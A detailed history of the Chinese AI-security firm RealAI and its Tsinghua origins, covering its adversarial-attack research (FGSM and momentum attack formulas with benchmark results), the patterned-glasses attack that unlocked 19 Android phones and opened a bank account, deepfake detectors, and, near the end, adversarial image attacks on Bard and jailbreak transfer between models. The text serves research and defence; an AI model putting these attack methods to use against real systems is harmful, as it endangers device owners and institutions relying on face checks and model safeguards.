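# RealAI (Ruilai Zhineng): its founding at Tsinghua University and its history as a company

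## The founding in 2018: a university institute and three people

RealAI is a Chinese company, founded in July 2018, that sells security for artificial intelligence. It tests AI systems for weaknesses, protects large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with software, and makes detectors for AI-generated fake pictures, video and voices. Its head office is on the 19th floor of a tower in Tsinghua Science Park in Beijing, and it has a second office in Shenzhen, according to the company-database entry Craft's *RealAI*. Craft also lists financial risk control and software for managing industrial equipment among its businesses, and RealAI's own recruitment notice lists AI security and specialised applications of large models as its main work.

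The company's Chinese name is 瑞莱智慧, or "Ruilai Zhihui" in the standard romanisation. "Ruilai Zhineng", which is also used in English, is a mistake. The name ends in *zhihui* (智慧, "wisdom"), not *zhineng* (智能, "intelligence"), which is the second half of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

### An institute in June, a company in July

On 28 June 2018, at a symposium with Google in Beijing, Tsinghua University announced a new Institute for Artificial Intelligence (清华大学人工智能研究院, the "Institute for AI"). According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018), its dean was Zhang Bo, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Andrew Yao, who had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, headed its academic committee. The institute would work on basic theory and cooperate with companies such as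 Google, Tencent and Sogou. Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong, argued that AI still lacked a theoretical framework and that universities were the right places to look for one.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, is often mentioned in accounts of the institute. Both Synced and VentureBeat's *Tsinghua University plans to open AI research center in China* place him on the university's advisory committee for computer science, a separate appointment that Tsinghua announced the same day. Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, wrote that Yao and Dean would both support the institute "through committee roles", which can easily be misread as meaning that Dean's committee was also part of the institute.

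RealAI was founded in July, at most five weeks after the institute. An institute that young can hardly have had results of its own to pass on, so whatever RealAI drew from it in 2018 must have come from people and research groups already at Tsinghua.

RealAI's standard description of its origin is 依托清华大学人工智能研究院发起设立, meaning that it was "initiated and set up" (发起设立) "relying on" or "with the backing of" (依托) Tsinghua University's artificial intelligence institute. The same wording appears in *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a report by the venture-capital news site 投中网. The phrase does not identify the founders, investors or shareholders. It would fit a company in which Tsinghua held a stake, or one that some Tsinghua researchers started with the institute's approval. A list of shareholders from the company register would settle the matter, but neither RealAI's notice nor the 投中网 report includes one.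 In *新青年创业场｜当AI迅速发展，谁来做那个守门人*, the Beijing Youth Daily reporter 温 (2026) used the stronger phrase 脱胎于 ("born out of") for the company's relationship to the institute, but this is not evidence of ownership either. It seems safest to describe RealAI as a company with Tsinghua's backing rather than as "Tsinghua-owned".

English-language reports have also confused two Tsinghua institutes. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) credits the founding to "Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research" but prints the Chinese name of a different body, the Institute for AI, beside it. The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) cannot have backed RealAI in 2018 because it opened only in 2020, under the computer scientist and entrepreneur Zhang Ya-Qin (Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University, *About Us*). The mistake is understandable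 because the institutes' English names nearly match, both founding heads have the surname Zhang, and AIR has its offices in the same science park as RealAI.

### Zhang, Zhu and Tian

The three people whom accounts of RealAI usually name come from one line of teachers and students.

Zhang Bo is the eldest. His World Robot Conference biography lists his fields as the theory of AI, neural networks and machine learning, with applications in pattern recognition and robotics. He helped to build Tsinghua's State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems and directed it from 1990 to 1996. He was dean of the Institute for AI when it launched in 2018 and later became its honorary dean. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center* gives him the later title, and by then Zhang Yaoxue was running the institute. Zhang Bo's influence on RealAI is clearest in how the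 company describes its work, as "third-generation AI", his name for a programme of combining knowledge with data to make AI safer and more reliable.

Zhu Jun was Zhang's doctoral student at Tsinghua. By his own account, he received his bachelor's degree there in 2005 and his doctorate in 2009, spent two years as a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and returned to Tsinghua in September 2011. He works on statistical machine learning. He became a professor in the computer science department and, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Information Sciences*, deputy director of the Institute for AI. A 2026 speaker's biography from Tsinghua University also lists him as associate dean of its new AI college. In 2023 he founded the video-generation company ShengShu. Neither Zhu's account of his career nor the conference biography of Zhang mentions RealAI, so they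 don't establish what titles the two men held there.

Tian Tian's role is clearer. He is the chief executive, and still held the post in July 2026, when 温 interviewed him. His personal page at Tsinghua University lists a bachelor's degree in 2013 and a doctorate in 2018, both in computer science, with spells at the internet company Baidu and the payments company Ant Financial along the way. He therefore went from doctoral student to company founder within a year. The page does not name his supervisor, but Zhu is the obvious candidate because he co-wrote all nine papers listed there. Most of those papers are about getting reliable labels from crowds of unreliable workers, which has little to do with security. The exception is a 2018 paper on attacking models that process graphs, meaning data in the form of networks. Tian's biography on the page still places him in Zhu's group at the Institute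 for AI. It dates from 2019 or later, judging by the reviewing duties listed below it, so the company and the laboratory were evidently still closely connected at that stage.

At least one more member of the group, Zihao Xiao, also went to RealAI. He finished a master's degree at Tsinghua University in 2018, and the university's *Alumni* list for the group lists him as "now at RealAI" but doesn't give his role.

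### How a small change fools a classifier

The group's most important expertise for the new company was in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong.

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ (a long list of pixel values) and returns a label. Its developers train it by adjusting the model to reduce a loss function $J(x, y)$, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker tries to increase the loss by changing the image, without altering the model or changing any pixel value by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The attack succeeds if the new image $x^*$ stays within that limit and $f(x^*) \neq y$. It is called non-targeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

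A toy example shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier computes the score $s = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, labeling the image "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. A picture of a cat has the values (0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50), so $s = 0.03$ and the label is correct. With the common loss $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, the loss is about 0.678. An attacker then changes each pixel by 0.01, lowering the first and third and raising the other two. The values become (0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51), the score falls to −0.01, the loss rises to about 0.698, and the label changes to "dog". Each change is small, but all four lower the score, for a total drop of 0.04. In an image with 100,000 pixels and weights of the same size, changing each pixel by 0.01 could shift the score by 1,000.

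The attacker in this example needed to know which way to move each pixel. For a real neural network the gradient $\nabla_x J$ supplies that information, since it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors published in 2015, uses only the direction:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

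Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which researchers call white-box access. Someone attacking a commercial face-recognition product usually lacks this access, so the attack is called black-box. Black-box attacks are still dangerous because an image that fools one model often fools another. This effect, called transfer, occurs because different models learn similar boundaries between their categories. An attacker can therefore build the image on their own model and then try it on the target.

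### The momentum attack

In October 2017, nine months before RealAI was founded, Zhu's group posted *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which presented a method for making such images transfer much better. The paper addresses a trade-off between two other methods. FGSM takes one big step, as if the loss rose in a straight line, and often fails even against the model it was computed on. An iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It almost never fails on that model, but it tends to settle on quirks that other models do not share, so its images transfer worse. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, when a model fits its training data too closely and performs badly on new data.

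Their remedy comes from the training of neural networks, where momentum is an old trick for keeping a search on course: each step follows a running total of past gradients as well as the latest one. In the attack, which has the name MI-FGSM, each of the $T$ steps has two parts:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

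The first line scales the new gradient to a standard size, since raw gradients vary widely between steps, and adds it to the running total $g$. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the past total to keep. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM, while $\mu = 1$ counts every past gradient in full. The second line moves each pixel by $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ in the direction of the running total, so the change over $T$ steps cannot exceed $\epsilon$. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. I-FGSM reverses direction at the third step. With $\mu = 1$, the running total is 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.7, so the pixel's value keeps increasing.

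To test this, Dong and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The models they tested classified all of these images correctly. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, took ten steps and set $\mu$ to 1, roughly the value at which transfer peaked. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified when the attacker computed the changes on a network called Inception v3.

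| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 with defensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Adding momentum more than doubled the iterative attack's success rate on the three ordinary black-box models without lowering it on the white-box model. But the model in the last column withstood more than nine in ten of the images. Its developers had trained it partly on adversarial examples, which was then the leading defence.

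Dong and colleagues got better results by attacking several models at once, reasoning that an image that fools many models probably exploits a weakness they share. They averaged the models' logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, and ran MI-FGSM on the result. Images computed on three other networks fooled Inception v3 87.9 percent of the time, against 72.1 percent without momentum. Against the models with defensive training, images computed on six other networks in twenty steps succeeded between 23 and 40 percent of the time, about double the rate for I-FGSM. Most of the images still failed against these models, but a bank would not want to rely on a defence that lets that many through.

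The method had an outside test at NIPS 2017, that year's main machine-learning conference, which ran a competition in adversarial attack and defence. The organisers supplied 5,000 images, set limits of between 4 and 16 on the change per pixel, and ran every team's attack images through every team's defence. Zhu's group won both the non-targeted and targeted attack contests. This is better evidence than the group's own experiments, because the attackers could not choose which defences they would face. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* took MI-FGSM as one of its starting points and reported higher success rates after adding a refinement to it.

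It is unclear how much of this work belonged to RealAI. Zhu is the paper's corresponding author, but neither Zhang nor Tian is among the seven authors, whose affiliations are Tsinghua's computer science department, two of its laboratories and Intel. Dong and colleagues also published the code for both winning entries, so any competitor could run them. The new company could take from the laboratory people who knew how such attacks work, and the commercial argument that keeping a model secret does not protect it. The experiments were less relevant to customers in one respect, because Dong and colleagues fed altered pixel values straight into the classifier, whereas someone trying to fool a face-recognition lock has to make the alteration work through a camera. RealAI's researchers set out to do this in their 2021 test of face unlocking on phones.

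## From attack research to "third-generation AI", 2018 to 2021

Most of the research behind RealAI's early security products was published under Tsinghua's name. In 2018 Zhu's group won an invitational contest in Las Vegas with a defence against adversarial examples, a program that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. The same method had already won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, where the group also won two prizes for attack. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) explain the method in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence"). An ordinary cleaning program is trained to restore the original pixels, but any noise it misses can grow as the image passes through the classifier's layers. The group instead trained its program so that the classifier's upper layers would respond to the cleaned image as they do to the original.

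A customer can't learn much from a contest win about how well a defence will withstand future attacks. The group began working on that problem in 2019, and one of the researchers was a RealAI employee.

### Fifteen attacks on sixteen models

In December 2019, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) published *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, and in 2020 they presented it at CVPR, one of the main computer-vision conferences. Six of the seven authors gave Tsinghua as their affiliation and the seventh, Zihao Xiao, gave RealAI, so the company can claim only part of the credit for the benchmark.

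In the paper, Dong and colleagues complained that researchers usually tested a new defence against a handful of attacks at a single setting, and that someone else soon broke it. They therefore ran 15 attacks against 16 image classifiers, eight for ImageNet pictures and eight for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. Two of the 16 had no defence and served for comparison.

The attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. Five are white-box attacks and four rely on transfer from a substitute model. Another four query the target, up to 20,000 times, and use the probabilities it returns. The last two get only the final label. For each pairing the researchers measured accuracy under attack:

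$$\text{Acc}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i^{adv}) = y_i\big)$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $x_i^{adv}$ is the attacked version of the $i$-th test image, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is the share of the $N$ images that the classifier still gets right when the attacker may change each one by at most $\epsilon$.

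Earlier papers mostly reported this share for one chosen $\epsilon$. Dong and colleagues plotted it over a whole range, and drew a second curve showing how accuracy falls as the attacker spends more steps or queries. The choice of $\epsilon$ can change which model appears more robust. For example, PGD-AT and TRADES are two versions of adversarial training, which means training a model on attack images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the TRADES model was more accurate than the PGD-AT model under white-box attack at $\epsilon = 0.05$ but less accurate at 0.15. The second curve distinguishes a model whose accuracy collapses after ten steps from one that stays accurate for a hundred, even if both end at zero.

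The table gives some single-setting results for CIFAR-10, as percentages of images classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The white-box and transfer columns use the iterative attack without momentum.

| Model | No attack | White-box | Transfer | Queries (NES) | Queries (NATTACK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
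| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Random noise (RSE) | 86.1 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Diverse ensemble (ADP) | 94.1 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |

Adversarial training performed best overall. It also helped against kinds of alteration that the developers had not trained for, such as those limited in total size rather than per pixel. However, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires a lot of extra computing.

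RSE's random noise seems to do more to hide the model's weakness from attackers who can't see inside it than to remove it. NES queries the model with slightly varied copies of an image and compares the scores to work out which way to push the image. Random answers disrupt that comparison, and RSE remained 79.7 percent accurate against NES. But NATTACK, which searches for a distribution of harmful changes, reduced its accuracy to 48.6 percent, and a white-box attacker reduced it to 23.5 percent.

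On CIFAR-10, momentum did not improve transfer, contrary to the group's earlier finding. The undefended network kept 71.5 percent accuracy against the momentum attack and 70.3 percent against the plain one. Momentum did help on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues suspect that larger images make it easier for the plain attack to overfit the substitute model, which would mean that the advantage they found in 2017 depends partly on image size.

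Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took a simpler approach in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that grew to more than 120 models. They tested every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A ranking is easier to use than a set of curves, but it requires fixing the size of the attack in advance, which Dong and colleagues had warned against. The Tsinghua group's follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), kept the curves and added AutoAttack.

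### Zhang Bo's three generations

The fullest statement of "third-generation AI" is an article Zhang, Zhu and Su published in September 2020. All three signed it as members of the Institute for AI. The article divides the history of AI by what its systems rely on.

The first generation is symbolic AI, in which programs apply written rules to symbols. It relies on knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The paper's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its builders drew rules from 700,000 master games and adjusted 6,000 parameters with the help of chess masters. Its search algorithm could examine 200 million positions a second. People can follow how a symbolic program reaches its answer, but they have to enter most of the knowledge by hand, and the approach works best where the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden, as in chess.

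The second generation, deep learning, replaces knowledge with data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned by playing against itself and needed no expert knowledge of the game. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Microsoft system that reached an error rate of 3.57 percent on ImageNet in 2015, below the human rate of 5.1 percent. Both figures allow five guesses per picture.

The article's case against deep learning begins with the theory that explains its success. Training chooses, from all the functions $f_\theta$ that a network can represent, the one with the lowest average loss $l$ on the data $D$:

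$$f^* = \arg\min_{f_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_D\,[\,l(f_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

As the number of examples grows, $f^*$ approaches the true relation between inputs and labels, provided that the choice of network and loss does not depend on the data, the supply of examples is practically unlimited, and the examples are complete and free of noise. Real data are always incomplete and noisy, so this guarantee does not hold for them.

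Zhang and colleagues use the momentum attack to show the consequences. Inception v3 correctly identified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39 percent confidence. After ten steps of the attack, the photograph looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it "dog" with 99.99 percent confidence. In another network, the group found a neuron that responded most strongly to one small patch of a bird's head. That network also labelled altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses "bird" when they set off the same neuron. This suggests that the errors occur because the network has learned recurring fragments rather than the parts that make something a bird.

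This is why robustness is so important to the argument. When a system that beats people on ordinary photographs mistakes a mountain for a dog, the mistake is harder to blame on a lack of data than a high overall error rate would be. Such mistakes are also dangerous wherever someone has a motive to deceive the system.

Third-generation AI would use all four ingredients: knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Zhang and colleagues describe two routes to it. One keeps two separate spaces, one of numerical vectors for perception and one of symbols for reasoning, and uses knowledge to guide the step from one to the other. The machine would learn that a dog has legs, a head and a tail, and would recognise the animal by assembling these parts. The other route turns everything, including words and facts, into vectors, because computers process them fast. It tries to fix deep learning's weaknesses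 without leaving the vector space, for example with Bayesian methods that build in prior knowledge and keep track of uncertainty. The researchers recommend pursuing both routes at once, since they doubt that anyone knows enough about the brain to rely on the first or enough about the limits of deep learning to rely on the second. They acknowledge that the goal was far off, and report that systems did only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions that combine text and pictures.

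The weak point in the argument is the link between knowledge and robustness. Zhang and colleagues observe that new attacks quickly break most defences, and they attribute this to deep learning's lack of understanding. There was good evidence for that diagnosis, but very little that adding knowledge would make networks more robust. The two defences they describe in detail contain no symbolic knowledge. One is the cleaning program from the contests, and the other is ADP, which trains several networks to agree on the right answer and disagree about the wrong ones, so that a single image will not easily fool them all. The article credits ADP with an effective gain in robustness, but in the group's own benchmark it kept only 12.2 percent accuracy against the white-box attack. The defences that did best, PGD-AT and TRADES, are second-generation methods, since they work by feeding the network more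 examples.

The English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023), cites more of the work on adversarial training. Its abstract also omits "trustworthy" from the earlier version's aim of "safe, trustworthy, reliable, and extensible" AI.

### What RealAI was selling by the end of 2020

RealAI offered at least two security products by December 2020. Both appear in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), an AI security framework from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. RealSafe was a commercial platform that used adversarial examples to test the security of computer-vision models. The other was a service for detecting faked faces and voices, which RealAI offered to video sites, forums and news organisations.

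This description is not fully independent, because RealAI helped to write the framework. It is listed first among the participating organisations, ahead of Baidu and Tencent. Yinpeng Dong, who was first author on both the momentum paper and the benchmark, was one of the drafters. Tsinghua is not on the list, so Dong presumably took part on RealAI's behalf.

The name RealSafe causes some confusion because Tsinghua also used it. In the slides for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, "RealSafe" is the free software library on which the Tsinghua group ran its benchmark. The library was available on the group's page and worked with both of the main neural-network frameworks. The group later renamed it, and thu-ml's *ARES* now includes the same 15 attacks and 16 defences. The shared name shows that the company and the laboratory were working together, though it doesn't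 establish that the company's commercial platform ran on the free code.

The market for such testing was small. Adversarial attack and defence had attracted more papers than any other topic in AI security, but Wei and colleagues described it as being in an exploratory period between academic research and commercial use. They also wrote that companies spent little on AI security and had weak foundations in it. Existing techniques could support only the lowest two of the framework's five levels of protection, which cover building models more securely and placing fixed defences around them.

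That may be why RealAI also went into financial risk control and software for industrial equipment, where customers already had budgets, but it is hard to say when it entered either field. Privacy-preserving computing, which lets organisations train a model together without handing over their data, was further along commercially. Wei and colleagues cite WeBank, ByteDance and JD Digits as examples of firms with commercial platforms for it. They don't list RealAI, which helped write the document, so any product it had in that field was probably minor or not yet launched.

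### Nineteen phones and a pair of glasses

RealAI did its best-known research from these years itself. In January 2021, Kang reported in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* that a RealAI team had used a photograph of a phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes. A tester wore the printed pattern on a spectacle frame and faced the phone.

The team tested the glasses on 20 phones. All 19 Android phones unlocked within 15 minutes, and the one iPhone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The Android phones came from the five leading Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to flagships, one of which had gone on sale the month before. The team also used the glasses to pass the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

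Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already used patterned glasses in 2016, printing spectacle frames that made a face-recognition network mistake the wearer for somebody else. They had full knowledge of the network. RealAI attacked finished products, presumably without access to their internals, and its success is what one would expect from the research on transfer. It also showed that such an attack could work through a camera, which the 2017 experiments had not tested.

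The test is less conclusive about adversarial examples in particular. Kang does not give the number of testers, owners or attempts, and does not mention trying an ordinary photograph of the owner's eyes on the same frame. That missing comparison matters most, because if a phone also opens for the plain photograph, its face check is crude and the computed pattern had little to do with the result.

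A count of unlocked phones also doesn't show how easily each one was fooled. A phone that opens once in fifty tries and one that opens every time would both have counted among RealAI's 19. IOActive (2022), a security firm that has tested phones with both flat-image and 3D face recognition, goes on after a first unlock to calculate how often the phone accepts the fake. This measure, the "spoof acceptance rate", comes from Google's requirements for Android devices.

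The iPhone probably resisted the attack because Apple's Face ID measures the shape of the face in three dimensions, and a flat pattern around the eyes leaves the wearer's nose, cheeks and jaw unchanged. But one phone is a small sample, and The Next Web (2019) reported that researchers had unlocked a victim's iPhone with a different kind of modified glasses and transferred the victim's money through a payment app. They had found that Face ID takes no 3D information from the eye area when it recognises that the user is wearing glasses.

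Researchers have since argued over how practical such attacks are. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, a 2025 conference paper, accepts that they work well against a face-recognition model on its own. Complete systems usually add a second model that looks for signs of a fake, and this catches a substantial number of the attacks. The paper proposes a method for fooling both models together, so it evidently treats the second check as an obstacle that attackers can overcome. Glasses have one advantage here over a photograph or a mask, because the wearer is a living person who can blink or turn on request. Their drawbacks are that poor light or a bad angle can spoil the pattern and that the pattern is conspicuous, which would matter a good deal at a staffed border gate but hardly at all to a thief alone with a stolen phone.

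RealAI said the algorithm was hard to develop but warned that attacks would become much easier if someone published it. The researchers advised makers of face-recognition apps to add a module, often called an AI firewall, that checks for adversarial examples during authentication. Wei and colleagues describe a version that reduces the number of colours in the incoming image, smooths it, and compares the model's outputs before and after. A large difference suggests tampering, because these changes usually disrupt a carefully computed adversarial pattern.

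The advice was reasonable, though RealAI had a commercial interest in raising the alarm. The benchmark also gives some reason for caution about such filters. JPEG compression alters images in a similarly crude way, and the model that relied on it kept only 3.2 percent accuracy against attackers who knew about it.

### A label for a detector

In July 2021, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, RealAI presented DeepReal, a platform for detecting deepfakes. The company had offered a detection service at least seven months earlier, so DeepReal was probably a new version of that service or a new name for it. In the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Ma (2021, *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*) reports an accuracy above 99 percent on academic test sets and on images from popular face-swapping tools such as the app ZAO, at 30 milliseconds a frame. The article does not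 identify who measured these figures.

Ma also confirms that Zhang Bo was RealAI's chief scientist. The headline describes DeepReal as "based on third-generation AI", which the article explains as AI that is safe, reliable and trustworthy. This definition no longer includes the union of knowledge and data, so the term could cover almost any security product.

RealSafe fits the "third-generation" label better, at least in part, because it tested for the weakness that was Zhang, Zhu and Su's main criticism of deep learning. Testing for a weakness is still some way from building AI without it. Nothing in Ma's account suggests that DeepReal reasoned with symbols or recognised a face by its meaningful parts. Tang Jiayu, a vice-president of RealAI, told Ma that deepfake detection was difficult partly because the algorithms had structural defects. Zhang, Zhu and Su had made much the same criticism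 of second-generation AI in their 2020 article.

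## From detecting fakes to securing large models, 2022 to 2026

RealAI's showroom in Beijing still displayed adversarial examples in November 2026, including the patterned glasses from the face-unlock test and clothing printed with a pattern that stops surveillance cameras from recognising the wearer as a person. But Beijing Daily's *AI鉴伪，如何“道高一丈”?* (2026) describes the company's core business as detecting AI-made fakes for institutions such as banks, government departments and the police.

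Demand for this grew as fakes became easier to make. Zhu Daixiang, whose company Hongshan Ruida teaches the public about fraud, told Beijing Daily that two or three years earlier a forger needed a lot of footage to produce even a blurry fake. By 2026 one photograph and a written description were enough for a lifelike video, and swapping faces during a live call was not difficult. Language models created a second market. In *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), an article on the AI security business, Li Mengran recounts that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the main worries were chatbots that invented facts, leaked private data or could be prompted to break their rules.

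Much of RealAI's older expertise carried over. A fake detector is a classifier, so people who know how to fool classifiers have a good idea of how a forger might get past one. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety training, resembles an adversarial example because in both cases the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for an input that produces the wrong output. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the search usually means rewriting the prompt many times. Like adversarial examples, jailbreaks can transfer between models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that jailbreaks written by R1 worked on R1 and on models from Google and Meta.

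### Why detectors fall behind

A detector learns from a collection of real and fake examples. For each example $x$ it outputs $p_\theta(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is fake, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average of

$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p_\theta(x) + (1-y)\ln(1-p_\theta(x))\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real example. This rewards the network for using any trace that separates the two groups, such as a blurred seam around a swapped face or a texture that one generator leaves behind. A new generator may leave neither, and the detector can then pass its output as real with high confidence.

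Tian Tian described the problem in a first-person article for People's Daily in November 2026, which 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) reposted as *破解AI换脸把戏，他们用AI“见招拆招”* (2026). He compares a conventional detector to a police officer with a fixed catalogue of criminals. He admits that for a while his team was always chasing the forgers, and that its first methods were not very accurate. These admissions qualify the figure of over 99 percent for DeepReal in 2021, which came from tests on familiar kinds of fake.

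The team's answer was a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution $q(\theta)$ over the possible values. The detector draws several sets of weights, judges the example with each, and averages the results:

$$p(\text{fake} \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_{\theta_s}(x), \qquad \theta_s \sim q(\theta)$$

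The spread of the scores is as useful as their average. Suppose five sampled versions of the network give one picture scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.57, and give another 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.65. Both average 0.55. Every version rates the first picture as ambiguous, but the scores for the second vary widely, which suggests that it is unlike the training data. Tian writes that a wide spread may indicate an unknown generator, heavy editing, or a mixture of human and machine work. His team trained the detector to output "uncertain" in such cases and then concentrated further training on them.

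The approach draws on Tian's student work in Bayesian deep learning, and it is one of the few clear cases of a RealAI product using a method that Zhang, Zhu and Su recommended for third-generation AI. It can still fail if a new generator leaves no traces that any version of the network can detect, because every version will then classify the picture as real.

Tian reports that the improved detector identifies more than 80 percent of synthetic material from new generation methods, with the rate of misjudgements "effectively controlled". This is more believable than the claim of 99 percent, and it concerns a harder task. But he doesn't name the generators, describe the test, explain how he counted the "uncertain" answers or give the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters a lot to a bank. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 daily face checks are fake, a detector that catches 80 of them and wrongly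 flags 1 percent of genuine customers will also stop 999 honest people, about twelve for every fraudster caught. At 0.1 percent, it will stop about 100.

The articles about DeepReal, RealBelieve (the company's 2024 detector) and the 2026 system cite no independent test of accuracy. In Science and Technology Daily's *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (2026), Wei Jiaqi, an expert at the security company Tianyi, said a good test should include the newest generators, unknown forgery methods and combinations of attacks, as well as samples the defenders already know. For RealAI, that would mean an outsider testing the detector on generators released after the detector's last update.

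### RealBelieve and the institutional customers

In June 2024 RealAI launched RealBelieve, a detection tool for ordinary users, as a beta. According to TMTPOST's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, it checked text, images, video and audio. Users could upload a file, as with earlier tools, or install a browser plug-in that warned them about likely AI-generated content as they browsed. It could also check whether a face in a video stream was genuine.

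The "world's first" in the headline is RealAI's own claim. The article compares RealBelieve with upload-only tools in general but names no competitor and gives no accuracy figures. A plug-in that runs all the time also needs a lower false-alarm rate than an upload tool, because it examines a lot of ordinary content that nobody had reason to suspect.

Real-time protection for the public was still rare more than two years later. Beijing Daily reported in November 2026 that China's national anti-fraud app could check images and videos only after the user uploaded them, so it could not interrupt a fraudulent video call. Some companies were developing software to warn users on the phone itself, mostly still in cooperation with phone makers. Neither this report nor Tian's article mentions RealBelieve.

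RealAI checks faces for banks and government departments, builds AI agents to help police with cases, and identifies AI-generated material for internet regulators. It also gives opinions on suspicious recordings of news events. Yang Jinwei, who runs its detection department, told Beijing Daily that criminals had modified phones to defeat checks that shine coloured light on the user's face, and had then used face-swapping to get into several commercial systems. Some gangs outside China sell their attacks as packaged tools, so breaking one identity-checking product exposes every institution that bought it. A group at RealAI reviews new models and forgery tools every week and tries to reproduce how they generate content.

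Attackers can fool a face-recognition system by showing a fake to its camera, or by bypassing the camera and feeding fake video straight into the software. 温 reported in July 2026 that criminals were using the first method, playing synthetic video on a high-definition screen. A Hangzhou court publicised a case of the second in October 2026. Two men had used photographs found online to make videos of other people nodding and blinking, then tampered with the camera data and passed a shopping platform's face check.

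An attacker who takes the second route controls every pixel, unlike the wearer of RealAI's glasses, and could in principle also add an adversarial pattern to the fake to fool the detector. This is a good reason not to rely on image analysis alone, and Wei recommends combining it with device checks, detection of injected video and a second form of identification. Even a perfect detector would block only one step in many frauds. Yang pointed out that victims have often already lost their identity documents, phone numbers and bank details, and that malicious software on the phone steals the verification codes.

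### Fooling chatbots with pictures

The group's attack research moved to language models in 2023, when chatbots began to accept images. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists both RealAI and Tsinghua as affiliations but doesn't specify which of its nine authors worked for the company. The researchers altered 100 pictures from the NIPS 2017 contest, using open models as stand-ins for the commercial ones, and asked each chatbot to describe the result. They again limited changes to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack counted as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, as when Bard described a panda's face as a woman's.

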